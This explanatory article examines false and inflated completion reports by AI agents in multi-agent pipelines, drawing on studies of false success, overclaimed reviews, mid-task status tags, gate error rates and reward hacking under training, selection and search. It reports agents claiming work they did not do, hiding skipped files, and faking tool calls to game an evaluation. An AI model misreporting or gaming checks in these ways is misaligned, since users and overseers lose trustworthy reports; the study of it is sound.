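# False and inflated completion reports in multi-agent AI systems

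## What a completion signal is and who relies on it

An AI agent is a large language model that uses tools, such as a file editor or a command line, in a loop and without step-by-step direction. A multi-agent system is several agents working together. Both definitions follow Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering account of a product in which one agent plans a research task and others run the searches. In such systems, a stage of work usually starts because an earlier agent, a test or a scoring model reports that the previous stage is done. That report is a completion signal, which here means any output that a later stage treats as evidence that a task is done. Completion signals can be false, and the agent that acts on one generally has less evidence about the work than the agent that sent it.

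### Three agents and a feature that does not work

Suppose the owner of an online shop wants customers to be able to download their invoices. A coding agent writes the feature, a test agent checks it, and a release agent puts it on the live site.

The coding agent writes a download function and tests it against a mock, a program that imitates the shop's file storage. The mock returns an invoice every time. The real storage service would reject the request because the new function doesn't have permission to read from it. The coding agent ends its run with the message "Done. Customers can now download their invoices, and all tests pass."

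The test agent receives this message and the changed code, but not the coding agent's transcript, the full record of commands and outputs. Nothing in the message shows that the only trial of the feature used a mock. The test agent could find this out by reading the test files, but its instructions are to run the tests, which now include one the coding agent wrote. All 41 tests pass, and the test agent returns the word "passed".

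The release agent receives the status "passed" and a version number. It has no list of the tests, and it cannot tell whether any of them used the real storage service. Its rule is to deploy any version with that status. It deploys this one and gets a normal response from the site's health check, which shows that the server is running. It then reports the release as complete, but the first customer to click the button gets an error page.

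Two of the three reports were accurate about what they covered. The tests passed and the release happened. Only the coding agent's sentence about customers was false. The release agent never received that sentence but acted on its consequences.

Real cases resemble each step. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which a developer challenged a coding agent's report and the agent then admitted the problem. One agent rebuilt a plugin, ran a 19-millisecond start-up test against a mock and told the user that the plugin should start normally; the user's next attempt hung. Another passed 225 tests and wrote "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository, which left the pull request the user cared about (a proposed change awaiting review) unchanged. A third reported a production service as "deployed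 and healthy" when the health result showed an older version and the new one had not yet started.

All of these reports went to a human, who noticed. Yang and colleagues leave the spread of such claims between agents to future work. It seems reasonable to infer that a downstream agent would have accepted them, since it would have received the same text and perhaps no instruction to try the plugin.

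### What crosses each handover

In many systems, an agent called an orchestrator divides work among subagents, which each do a part and report back. According to the documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building such systems, a subagent's tool calls and their results stay inside the subagent, and only its final message returns to the orchestrator. The orchestrator may then summarise that message in its own answer, so the user reads a summary of a summary. This design is useful because a subagent can go through dozens of files without filling up the orchestrator's context, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. The toolkit also keeps subagent transcripts in separate files, so evidence of the work exists, but by default the orchestrator relies on the subagent's own account of it.

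A gate is a rule, program or model that decides whether work may pass to the next stage. The release agent's rule, deploy on "passed", is a gate. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) sketches an even simpler one, a program that searches an agent's output for the text "tests: pass" and so coordinates the work without verifying it. In the paper's account, someone looking for the responsible party after an incident finds that the human reviewer relied on the automated checks, which relied on a status that an agent reported, and that nobody both approved the change and understood it. The paper argues from a schematic workflow and offers no measurements, but the invoice example fits its account closely.

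*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two authors, uses the term "semantic laundering" for cases where a system accepts a weakly supported statement as an observation after it passes through a trusted interface. Here, the release agent receives the same "passed" whether it rests on 41 relevant tests, 41 irrelevant ones or none.

Completion authority is the power to declare a task done, and it helps to separate it from the job of doing the task. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) build a system in which the agent does the work and an independent program decides whether the required result came about. The shop formally has a similar separation, since the coding agent cannot deploy anything. In practice, the coding agent wrote the feature, its only test and the message announcing it, and the two later agents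 added very little.

### The forms a signal takes

Completion signals differ in who produces them and in who could alter them, by accident or otherwise.

| Signal | Who or what produces it | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing message | The agent that did the work | That agent, and any agent that summarises or forwards the message |
| Status field | The agent, or the software that runs the agent (the harness) | Anyone or anything with write access to the field |
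| Exit code (the number a program returns when it ends; zero conventionally means no error) | The program that ran | An agent that can edit the program or choose what to run |
| Test result | The test-running software | Whoever writes or selects the tests, often the same agent that wrote the code |
| Judge score | A judge model, which scores or approves the output of other models | The operator who writes its instructions, and the upstream agent through the text that the judge reads |
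| Leaderboard rank | The organisation that runs the benchmark | That organisation, and developers through what they submit and how they tune their systems |

Status fields need the most care because the same word can come from different sources. In Anthropic's toolkit, the harness returns "completed" when a subagent that the orchestrator is waiting for finishes, and it marks the output as partial if the subagent reached its turn limit. Here "completed" describes the run, and the work may still be wrong. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping, the agent itself writes "success" or "fail" to a database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that two of the four agent designs in the published AppWorld results write "success" every time they finish, whatever the outcome, so a gate that reads this field from these designs can detect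 only that the agent has stopped.

Judge scores can look more independent than they are. The judge in Anthropic's research system gives each output a score between 0 and 1 and a pass or fail grade, using criteria such as factual accuracy and completeness. But if a judge reads the agent's closing message, the message can influence the score. Advani found that judges rated confidently worded transcripts as more complete regardless of what had happened. A leaderboard rank is even less direct evidence of completion, because it summarises performance on past tasks and people use it to choose an agent before the new task begins.

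### False success, overclaim and what lies behind them

A false success is a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. Advani's example is an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, when the airline's database has no record of this. An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened. It distinguishes this from hallucination, which researchers check against the input or general knowledge. The evidence against an overclaim is already in the agent's context.

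The two do not always occur together. "Customers can now download their invoices" was a false success, while "all tests pass" was true. If the test agent had written "passed" without running anything, that would have been an overclaim even if the feature had worked. Yang and colleagues use a broader category, unfaithful claims, which also includes statements that go beyond what the record supports. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the 435 work reports they sampled. Developers also track the problem. In a September 2026 system card (the document that accompanies a model's release), Anthropic describes its model Mythos 5.1 as less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

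None of these definitions mentions a cause, and the coding agent's "done" could have at least four.

- **Honest error.** The agent mistook the mock for the real storage service and reported what it had wrongly concluded.
- **Careless overstatement.** The agent's context showed that it had used a mock. "Works against the mock" was all it had established, and it wrote something bigger.
- **A learned habit.** During training, reports that announced completion earned higher rewards, and the model now tends to produce them whether or not the work is finished.
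- **Deliberate deception.** The agent had registered that the download would fail, and wrote "done" in order to have the work accepted.

The causes of a false report can overlap, since a learned habit may well produce a careless sentence. It is often impossible to tell from records of real work which cause was responsible. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues created four to-do files alongside six existing ones and reported a total of fourteen. Miscounting is the obvious explanation. Another agent cut a code checker's output down to a line stating that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. It then announced "All clean", although that line can appear alongside errors. This might be an honest misreading, carelessness or habit.

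Most studies measure the mismatch and leave its cause open, often on purpose. Advani compares the agent's claim with the state of a database. Smyth and colleagues compare it with the transcript, using a definition chosen to require no inference about intent. They suggest that as tasks get harder, finishing them takes more effort while claiming to have finished still takes little, so training that does not distinguish between the two may favour the claim. They state that testing this explanation was beyond the scope of their work.

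Evidence of deliberate deception is rarer and comes from more unusual settings. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated to break into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls, and some agents expected a scorer to inspect those transcripts, so carelessness is a poor explanation. The incident did involve a multi-agent system, but the agents were attacking a scoring mechanism, and it is unclear how much this reveals about an agent reporting on an invoice button.

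The release agent deploys in all four cases, so the cause makes no difference to the shop's customers, but it does affect how to fix the problem. A test against the real storage service would expose the honest error. Correcting a habit requires changing what training rewards, and dealing with a deceptive agent requires evidence that it cannot tamper with.

### Goodhart's law and the two error rates

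Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The law predicts that agents trained or selected by a completion signal will score better on it, while their work may stay the same or get worse.

When this happens, the result is proxy gaming, which means raising a measured stand-in for a goal without achieving the goal, because the stand-in is what gets rewarded or selected. Proxy gaming does not require intent. If the shop's owner tried several coding agents and kept the one whose work most often came back "passed", the choice would favour an agent that writes undemanding tests, even if that agent was not trying to make them easy to pass.

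How much harm a false signal does depends on the gate. A gate's false-accept rate is the share of unfinished or wrong work that it accepts. Its false-reject rate is the share of finished, correct work that it rejects. An experiment by Orzechowski and colleagues provides counts for both. They gave agents built on seven models the task of copying a file to a named site in a live data service within 30 seconds. A program outside the agent's session read the state of the service every three seconds to check whether the copy had arrived in time. The table shows what a gate would have done in the 56 trials without an injected fault if it had accepted every agent's report.

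| | Copy arrived in time | Copy did not arrive in time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reported completion (gate accepts) | 24 | 21 |
| Agent did not report completion (gate turns back) | 9 | 2 |
| Total | 33 | 23 |

The false-accept rate is 21 out of 23, or 91%, and the false-reject rate is 9 out of 33, or 27%. Some of the 21 copies may have arrived late rather than not at all, because copies that arrived after the deadline counted as failures. Each trial tested one agent against one check, so the figures apply to a single handover, not a chain of them.

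Both rates are easy to confuse with the share of accepted work that is bad. Here the gate would have accepted 45 reports, 21 (47%) of which were wrong. That share depends on how much of the work reaching the gate is bad. If only 5 jobs in every 100 were bad, a gate with the same two error rates would accept about 74 of the 100, and only about 6% of those would be wrong. The shop's owner, counting broken features on the live site, might conclude that the gate had become much better at catching bad work, even though it would still accept nine bad jobs in ten.

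## How often agents report success they have not achieved

Advani found that customer-service agents falsely reported success in 616 of 9,876 runs. That is 6% of all runs, which is how often a customer receives a false report, and 36% of the 1,730 runs that failed. Rates in other studies range from under 2% to over 80%, in large part because the studies use different denominators and some define false reports more broadly.

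### Customer service and personal apps

The 9,876 runs come from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. The benchmark's software determines success by comparing the final state of the environment with the state the task called for, so the result doesn't depend on anything the agent wrote.

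It does not record whether a failing agent admitted the failure, so Advani searched the closing message of each failed run for two sets of phrases. The first set was claims of completion, such as "successfully" and "all set", and the second was admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" and "transferred to a human". Advani counted a message as a false success if it matched only the first set, an honest failure if it matched only the second, and ambiguous if it matched both or neither.

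| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

Phrase search is a crude method, but it agreed with Advani's hand labels in 91.5% of the 200 cases checked. GPT-5, given the same definitions, agreed with the hand labels in only 83.5%. The check covered false successes and honest failures, but not the fifth of messages labeled ambiguous. If every ambiguous message were a false success in less standard wording, the overall false-success rate would be 56%.

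The rate also varies widely by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model is a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. In its false successes, the chain of thought tended to contain arguments that the requested action should have worked, without any check of whether it had. This is one model on one benchmark, so it shows that reasoning doesn't guarantee accurate reports, but not that reasoning makes them worse.

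Advani's second dataset, which uses AppWorld, counts a run as a false success if the agent wrote "success" in its status field but the benchmark's own tests of the apps' state failed. This label doesn't require interpreting the agent's sentences, so it avoids the objection that labels based on wording measure writing style.

In the AppWorld data, the agent had written "success" in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%). Advani left out two agent designs that write "success" every time they finish, because for them the rate would only have measured how often they fail. Advani also left out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing any status. Including those designs would have raised the figure, and including the runs without a status would have lowered it. The models are now old (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder), so the result is better evidence that false success exists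 outside conversation than of how common it is today.

In AppWorld, agents falsely reported success on 88% of the tasks they failed at the lowest of three difficulty levels and 70% at the highest. On the easy tasks, agents that wrongly wrote "success" had made 23 calls to the apps on average, against 37 for agents that wrote "fail", so they seem to have given up looking early. The share of failures reported as success was 94.5% for tasks in the music app Spotify and 65.2% for tasks in Amazon's shop, where Advani suggests that a missing order or payment is harder to overlook. Hard tasks may still produce more false reports in total, because agents presumably fail more of them.

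Both datasets consist of single agents working alone or with a simulated customer. It is an inference, though a modest one, that a downstream agent would receive false reports at a similar rate, since a pipeline could easily read the same closing message or status field.

### Why telecom is different

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the environment. In telecom, the simulated customer also has some control and can check the state independently. Agents may stop making false claims when someone else can check, but this difference between the tasks does not prove it.

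Advani offers this only as a hypothesis. There is only one domain of this kind, it produced only 15 false successes, and it differs from the other two in more than who can check. The labelling method may also contribute. A closing message that hands the customer to a human counts as an honest failure, so if failed telecom runs often end in a handover, for whatever reason, the phrase search will find few false successes there. Isolating the effect of checking would require running the same tasks with and without the customer's ability to check.

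*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested a set of mostly newer models on the telecom tasks and required them to end every reply to the customer with a status tag. Some tags announced completion while the task was unfinished, even though the customer could still check. A tag in the middle of a task is a different signal from a closing message, so the two results don't conflict. But the presence of a second party who could check was not enough to keep every completion signal accurate.

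### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth and colleagues measured overclaims, which an agent can make whether or not its work succeeds. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios, each with a folder of files for an agent to review. In one, the agent turns a software team's backlog into a planning brief, and in another it checks a collection of mathematical proofs. In the other three, it examines code for security problems, infrastructure faults or readiness for release. All the files fit within each model's context, so no agent has to skip any for lack of room. The prompts put no pressure on the agent and ask it to explain how it scoped its review.

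The researchers ran twelve models, 20 times per scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. They checked each run's transcript to see which files the agent had "touched". A file counts as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appears in no other file. This test is lenient because a single search result is enough, though a filename in a directory listing is not. Files that a subagent read also count.

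Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Of those runs, 80.4% were misleading, meaning that the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the skipped files. Each scenario also contained one to four planted defects, which help show the effect of skipping files.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
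| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

Runs with a false claim of full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as runs that touched every file (58.2% against 32.4%). These percentages count each check for a defect separately, so a run in a scenario with four defects counts four times. The misses came from unread evidence rather than from the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed defects most often, but their reports were still more useful to the next reader, who knew that there was something left to check.

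Under the lenient test, an agent that opened each file, read only the top and reported a thorough review would count as complete. Agents read every line in only 19.3% of runs. In 17.8% of the runs where they opened every file, they read less than half of the lines.

Models differ in how they mislead. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate, at 59.0% of its incomplete runs, and all of its misleading reports made explicit false claims. Grok-4.6 made such claims in only 8 of 100 runs but left the gap unmentioned in 54. It ranks as the most honest of the twelve models if only explicit false claims are counted, but fifth if omissions are included. The count that includes omissions is probably the relevant one for an orchestrator, which is likely to treat a review that mentions no gaps as complete.

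Part of this evidence comes from multi-agent systems. The agents could use subagents, and some often did. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, delegated in 61 of its 100 runs. But the final report went to a user rather than to another agent.

Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from the rates. The researchers made the scenarios demanding on purpose because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates may be much lower for a routine review of three files. The measure of touched files is mechanical, but a judge model (Claude Opus 4.8) decided whether each incomplete report had admitted the gap, hidden it or denied it.

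### Work reports from real coding sessions

Benchmarks do not show whether any of this happens in ordinary work. The 37% that Yang and colleagues found comes from conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. They drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, which gave them 435 reports of actual work. One researcher compared every report with the records that preceded it, and another verified the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it plainly went beyond them. They did not count claims that the records could not settle, or claims whose only fault was the lack of a test.

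Of the 162 reports with an unfaithful claim, 100 contained two or more. Yang and colleagues say this figure describes their sample and is not an estimate for the whole collection. The developers had also chosen to publish their logs, so they are early adopters and may not be typical.

The figure covers more than false claims of completion. One report in the sample described a list with "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a "Load more" button. The list existed and worked, so the error would not have caused problems for a downstream agent that needed a working list. Other unfaithful claims concern the central part of the task.

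The researchers' main example shows how an agent can report false success without making anything up. A user reported that a program was failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added calls to a routine that was meant to set up the database, and told the user that this ensured the tables existed before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server, got the same errors, and reported them to the agent, which then looked at the routine itself. The routine split its database commands into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Because every chunk began with a comment, the routine ran none of the commands.

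The agent had changed the code, and a reviewer would have found the new calls, but the agent had never observed a table. It had inferred the result from the step that was supposed to produce it. Yang and colleagues found 56 claims of this kind in a separate collection of 339 claims that agents had made and then withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. Overstated success of all kinds accounted for 69.3% of the collection. That percentage does not measure how common false reports are, because every claim in the collection was already known to be a problem. It probably also overstates the share of success claims among all unfaithful claims, since users notice a broken feature more readily than a wrong file count.

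Correcting such a report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user (median three) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6). Users uncovered all of these cases by challenging the reports. An agent told to take over the database task and build on it might also have discovered the missing tables, but only if its own work involved them.

### Reports made partway through a task

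Many agent frameworks use the model's own signals to decide whether a loop continues or stops, so a mid-task report can matter as much as the final one. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to restore a customer's mobile connection to at least 200 Mbps. It measured 27.5 Mbps but declared the task done, and the loop stopped.

To test how reliable such signals are throughout a task, they added an instruction to tau2-bench requiring the agent to end every reply to the customer with a tag for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, acted but not finished, or completed. Before looking at the agent's answer, they determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state.

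Of the eleven models run on all the telecom tasks, four hardly ever supplied the tag. Several of the others were accurate at the start and end of a task but poor in between. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right tag at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time mid-task. In the five models whose weakest stage was the middle, 82% to 90% of the wrong mid-task tags erred on the side of caution, naming a stage the task had already passed. The other 10% to 18% marked the task complete too early.

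To study what prompts a false "completed", Wang and colleagues built twelve scripted tasks, because real conversations differ in too many ways to show this. They wrote the history of each task in advance, so that its true state was the same whatever the model did. In one experiment, the agent had finished the first of two steps, and 6.2% of replies wrongly announced completion. When the researchers removed the tool for the second step and added a field stating that another system would handle it, the rate rose to 64.4%. It rose for all nine models, by 9 to 88 percentage points.

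This experiment changed two things at once. A follow-up separated them, along with a third, by varying each factor independently of the others:

- **Responsibility.** The remaining step belonged either to the agent or to another system.
- **Tool.** The agent either still had the tool for that step or had lost it.
- **Feedback.** The latest message suggested either that the matter was resolved or that there was still a problem.

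The experiment combined three factors with two settings each (a 2×2×2 design), and the task was unfinished in all eight combinations. To measure each factor's effect, the researchers compared its two settings and averaged over the other two factors. They did this for eight models and three wordings of the scripts.

Removing the tool increased false reports of completion for every model and every wording. It also increased correct reports for most models, because models without the tool were more likely to report at all, and some of the additional reports were correct. Assigning the step to another system also increased false reports, but it improved overall accuracy for some models and reduced it for others. The feedback had no consistent effect.

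The agents may have meant something true. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that has done its share and can do no more might well use "completed" to mean "nothing remains for me to do". Agents in a chain are normally in this position at every handover. If the next agent takes "completed" to mean "the task is finished", the second step never happens, even though no agent has been careless or dishonest. This misreading is an inference, because the experiment did not include a second agent, only a field that mentioned another system. But of the results on how often agents report falsely, this one is the closest to the conditions inside a pipeline.

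When asked directly about the state of the task, six models that had already given a wrong "completed" repeated it in all 820 answers. Agents that had only left out the tag gave the right stage in 98% of cases when asked a similar question.

False completion was much rarer when the agents worked through similar tasks live and software stopped the run whenever an agent gave a "completed" tag or omitted the tag. In this system, premature "completed" tags ended 1.6% of runs, while missing tags ended 22.7% with the work unfinished.

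### Finished work that agents do not report

A gate that relies on the agent's own report can also reject finished work. The newest models in the tau2-bench experiment underreported their progress more often than they overreported it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 gave the right tag at 74% to 100% of mid-task points but at only 48% to 64% of points where the task was complete. When they named the wrong stage for a completed task, it was always an earlier one. Some of these tasks end with a transfer to a human, which a model may reasonably not classify as a solution. GPT-6 Astra also put its tags inside a formatting wrapper, which the researchers removed before calculating the scores given here. Their strict parser rejected the wrapped tags, so a gate using that parser would have received no valid report from GPT-6 Astra at any stage.

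*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot-control agents in a simulated household and scored separately whether they reached the goal and whether they reported it correctly. The agents saw only a camera image, got no signal that an action had worked, and had to end each episode with a report such as "success", "on" or "closed". Each model ran 1,000 episodes.

The models Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each reached the goal in about 40% of episodes. Doubao reached it and reported it correctly in 37.1% of episodes, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL reached the goal, it mostly kept moving around the house and ran out of steps without reporting anything.

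GPT-5.4 ended 54.0% of all episodes with a false report of success, and Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9% that way. For each of the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, between 65% and 88% of these false reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress. The data don't show whether the agents misread the scene or used the report as a way to end the episode.

More detailed feedback on individual actions did not reliably fix this. When the researchers told the agents whether an object was out of reach or a path was blocked, Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but its correct reports rose by less than one point, partly because it ran out of steps more often. These agents had to judge everything from images, whereas a coding agent usually sees error messages and test results, so these rates are a poor guide to how often coding agents make false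 reports.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that did receive feedback on their movements. The agents wrote code to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking and handing over objects, and called a function named "done" when they judged a task complete. A hidden program then checked the physical result, since a task can fail even when the arm completes every movement it was told to make. Nine combinations of model and harness succeeded in 184 of 675 attempts. The paper lists judging completion among the agents' recurring difficulties, along with aligning objects and keeping hold of them.

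An agent can falsely report success only on attempts it fails, so its number of failures is an upper limit on its false reports. The best combination, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, failed 20 of its 75 attempts, while the weakest failed 73. A more capable agent therefore has fewer opportunities for a false report, even if it is no more candid about its failures.

### What each rate is a share of

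A downstream agent needs to know what share of the completion reports it receives are false. Two of the studies allow a rough minimum estimate. If all 8,146 successful tau2-bench runs ended with a claim of completion, then 616 of 8,762 such claims were false, or 7%. If all 366 complete reviews in OverclaimBench claimed to be complete, then 409 of 775 such claims were false, or 53%. Both shares would be higher if some successful agents made no such claim. Most of the gap between them arises because agents did the work 82% of the time in tau2-bench and 32% of the time in OverclaimBench.

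The last column of the table shows which error rate each figure would correspond to in a gate that simply believed the agent.

| Figure | Source | Share of what | For a gate that believed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% (45% airline, 47% retail, 3% telecom) | Advani, tau2-bench | Failed runs | False-accept rate |
| 75.8% | Advani, AppWorld | Failed runs with a recorded status, from two agent designs | False-accept rate for those runs |
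| 67.9% | Smyth and colleagues | All reviews (counts unfinished work, not false reports) | Neither |
| 80.4% | Smyth and colleagues | Reviews that skipped at least one file | False-accept rate, if the gate takes silence for completion |
| 58.2% against 32.4% | Smyth and colleagues | Checks for a single planted defect | Neither |
| 37% | Yang and colleagues | Sampled work reports, whether or not the work succeeded | Neither |
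| 69.3% | Yang and colleagues | Claims already identified as unfaithful | Neither |
| 6.2% and 64.4% | Wang and colleagues | Replies at a scripted point where the task is unfinished | False-accept rate at that point |
| 1.6% | Wang and colleagues | All live runs in which the tag controlled stopping | Neither |
| 54.0% and 69.9% | Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | All episodes, whatever the outcome | Neither |
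| 50% (201 of 399) | Chen and colleagues, InternVL3.5-38B | Episodes in which the agent reached the goal | Part of the false-reject rate |

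## How optimisation separates the report from the work

### What an accepted report is worth

How far a downstream agent can trust accepted work depends on the gate's error rates and on how hard the task is. Let p be the probability that an attempt at the task succeeds. Let t be the gate's true-accept rate, which is the share of finished, correct work that it lets through (one minus the false-reject rate), and let a be its false-accept rate. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that accepted work is done is

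P(done | accepted) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)a)

The numerator is the good work that gets through, and the denominator adds the bad work that gets through with it.

Suppose a gate accepts all good work (t = 1) and 5% of bad work (a = 0.05). On an easy task, where the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the formula gives the probability that accepted work is good as 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05), or about 0.99. On a hard task, where the agent succeeds 2% of the time, the probability is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or about 0.29, so about seven in ten "passed" results are wrong.

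Acceptance changes the odds that the work is done, multiplying them by t/a. Here the factor is 20, which turns odds of 4 to 1 into 80 to 1, and odds of 1 to 49 into 20 to 49. If t is no larger than a, acceptance is no evidence of success. In the file-copying experiment by Orzechowski and colleagues, t/a was about 0.8, because agents reported completion less often when the copy had arrived in time than when it had not. With 56 trials, that difference could be due to chance, but the counts give no sign that the reports were informative.

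### Retrying until the gate accepts

Many pipelines let an agent retry when a gate rejects its work. Suppose each attempt at the hard task uses nothing from earlier attempts. The gate accepts 6.9% of attempts, and the loop stops at the first acceptance.

| Attempts allowed | Gate accepts something | Accepts finished work | Accepts unfinished work | Share of accepted work that is done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
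| 1 | 6.9% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 10 | 51% | 15% | 36% | 29% |
| 50 | 97% | 28% | 69% | 29% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 29% | 71% | 29% |

The last column is constant because the chance that an attempt is good and accepted is the same every time, as is the chance that it is bad and accepted. Retries make the pipeline more likely to deliver something, which raises the chance that it delivers unfinished work as finished from 5% to 71%. With no false accepts, the pipeline would deliver finished work within 50 attempts 64% of the time, but this gate usually accepts a bad attempt before a good one comes along.

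Retries also change which tasks the accepted work comes from. Suppose a pipeline receives 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones of the kinds above. With one attempt each, the gate accepts about 44 results, of which 3 are bad (7%). If the agents retry until the gate has accepted a result for every task, it accepts 100 results, of which 36 are bad, although neither the gate nor the agents have changed.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same pattern in real code. Solutions were accepted if they passed the tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, and counted as correct if they also passed a much larger hidden set. Weaker models' accepted solutions failed the hidden tests more often, and several of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. With a penalty for each wrong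 solution accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computing, and could be zero if the penalty exceeded the value of a correct solution. The models are from 2024 and the effect came largely from problems with poor tests, so the numbers will not carry over to current agents.

After a false reject in such a loop, the agent can try again. The extra attempt is the only harm if the gate never accepts bad work, but *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, warns that software tests can err in both directions. When a gate also accepts some bad work, false rejects make its acceptances less trustworthy. If the gate above rejected half of all good work, the probability that accepted work on the hard task is good would fall from 0.29 to 0.17.

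Agents often see why the gate rejected their work, which breaks the assumption that attempts are independent. Feedback may help an agent do the task, which raises p, or help it produce bad work that the gate accepts, which raises a. Suppose that after several rejections p has risen from 0.02 to 0.1 and a from 0.05 to 0.3. Now 27% of accepted work is done, slightly less than before, even though the agent is five times as likely to do the task. If the agent has learned only about the gate, so that p is still 0.02, the figure drops to 6%.

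### Training, selection and search

A gate's false-accept rate therefore depends on the work that reaches the gate, and three common practices favour work that it wrongly accepts.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. If the grader cannot fully check the work, describing it more convincingly can raise the score as much as improving it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) documents this in a model trained first on example answers and then against a judge model with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. As training went on, the model's responses increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the task required, and the judge could still score them highly. *OPD Before RL* measures the effect by having a judge regrade the suspicious responses, told to quote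 supporting text for each content criterion and give no credit for claims alone. The model was answering questions rather than handing work to another agent, but the same pressure could affect a coding agent's closing message.

Selection can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose one agent completes 90% of its tasks and falsely reports success on 13% of its failures, while another completes 60% and falsely reports success on 79% of its failures. These false-report rates are the lowest and highest among Advani's models. If both agents report all their real successes, the better one reports success on 91.3% of tasks and the worse one on 91.6%. An orchestrator that assigned work based on past reports would slightly prefer the worse agent. Trying many agents and keeping the one with the best score, as developers can do with leaderboard entries, makes it more likely that the winner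 was chosen because of scoring errors.

Search can optimise a system's output while it runs, without any change to the model. A program may generate ten versions of a piece of work and pass on the one that a judge model scores highest, or use each score to decide what to try next. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports seeing more cheating when he applied more computing to a task through methods such as best-of-k, which keeps the best of several attempts. He also reports that runs which cheated and overstated their results accomplished less but looked better to AI reviewers. These are impressions from his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The tasks that received more computing were also larger and harder, which might explain part of the pattern.

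### Why almost any proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward "unhackable" if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected value of the true reward. They show that hardly any proxy meets this condition when all stochastic policies (rules for choosing actions that may involve chance) are available to the agent.

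A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a coding agent can do one of three things.

| Behaviour | Gate's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the feature unwritten | 0 | 0 |
| Writes a working feature with few tests | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Writes a working feature with thorough tests | 1 | 1 |

The three behaviours rank in the same order by score and by value, so switching from one to another with a higher score never lowers the value. But if the agent can mix them, a higher score can come with a lower value. Suppose it does the thorough job on 60% of tasks and nothing on the rest, so that its score and value both average 0.6. Compared with always writing a working feature with few tests, this raises the score from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers the value from 0.9 to 0.6.

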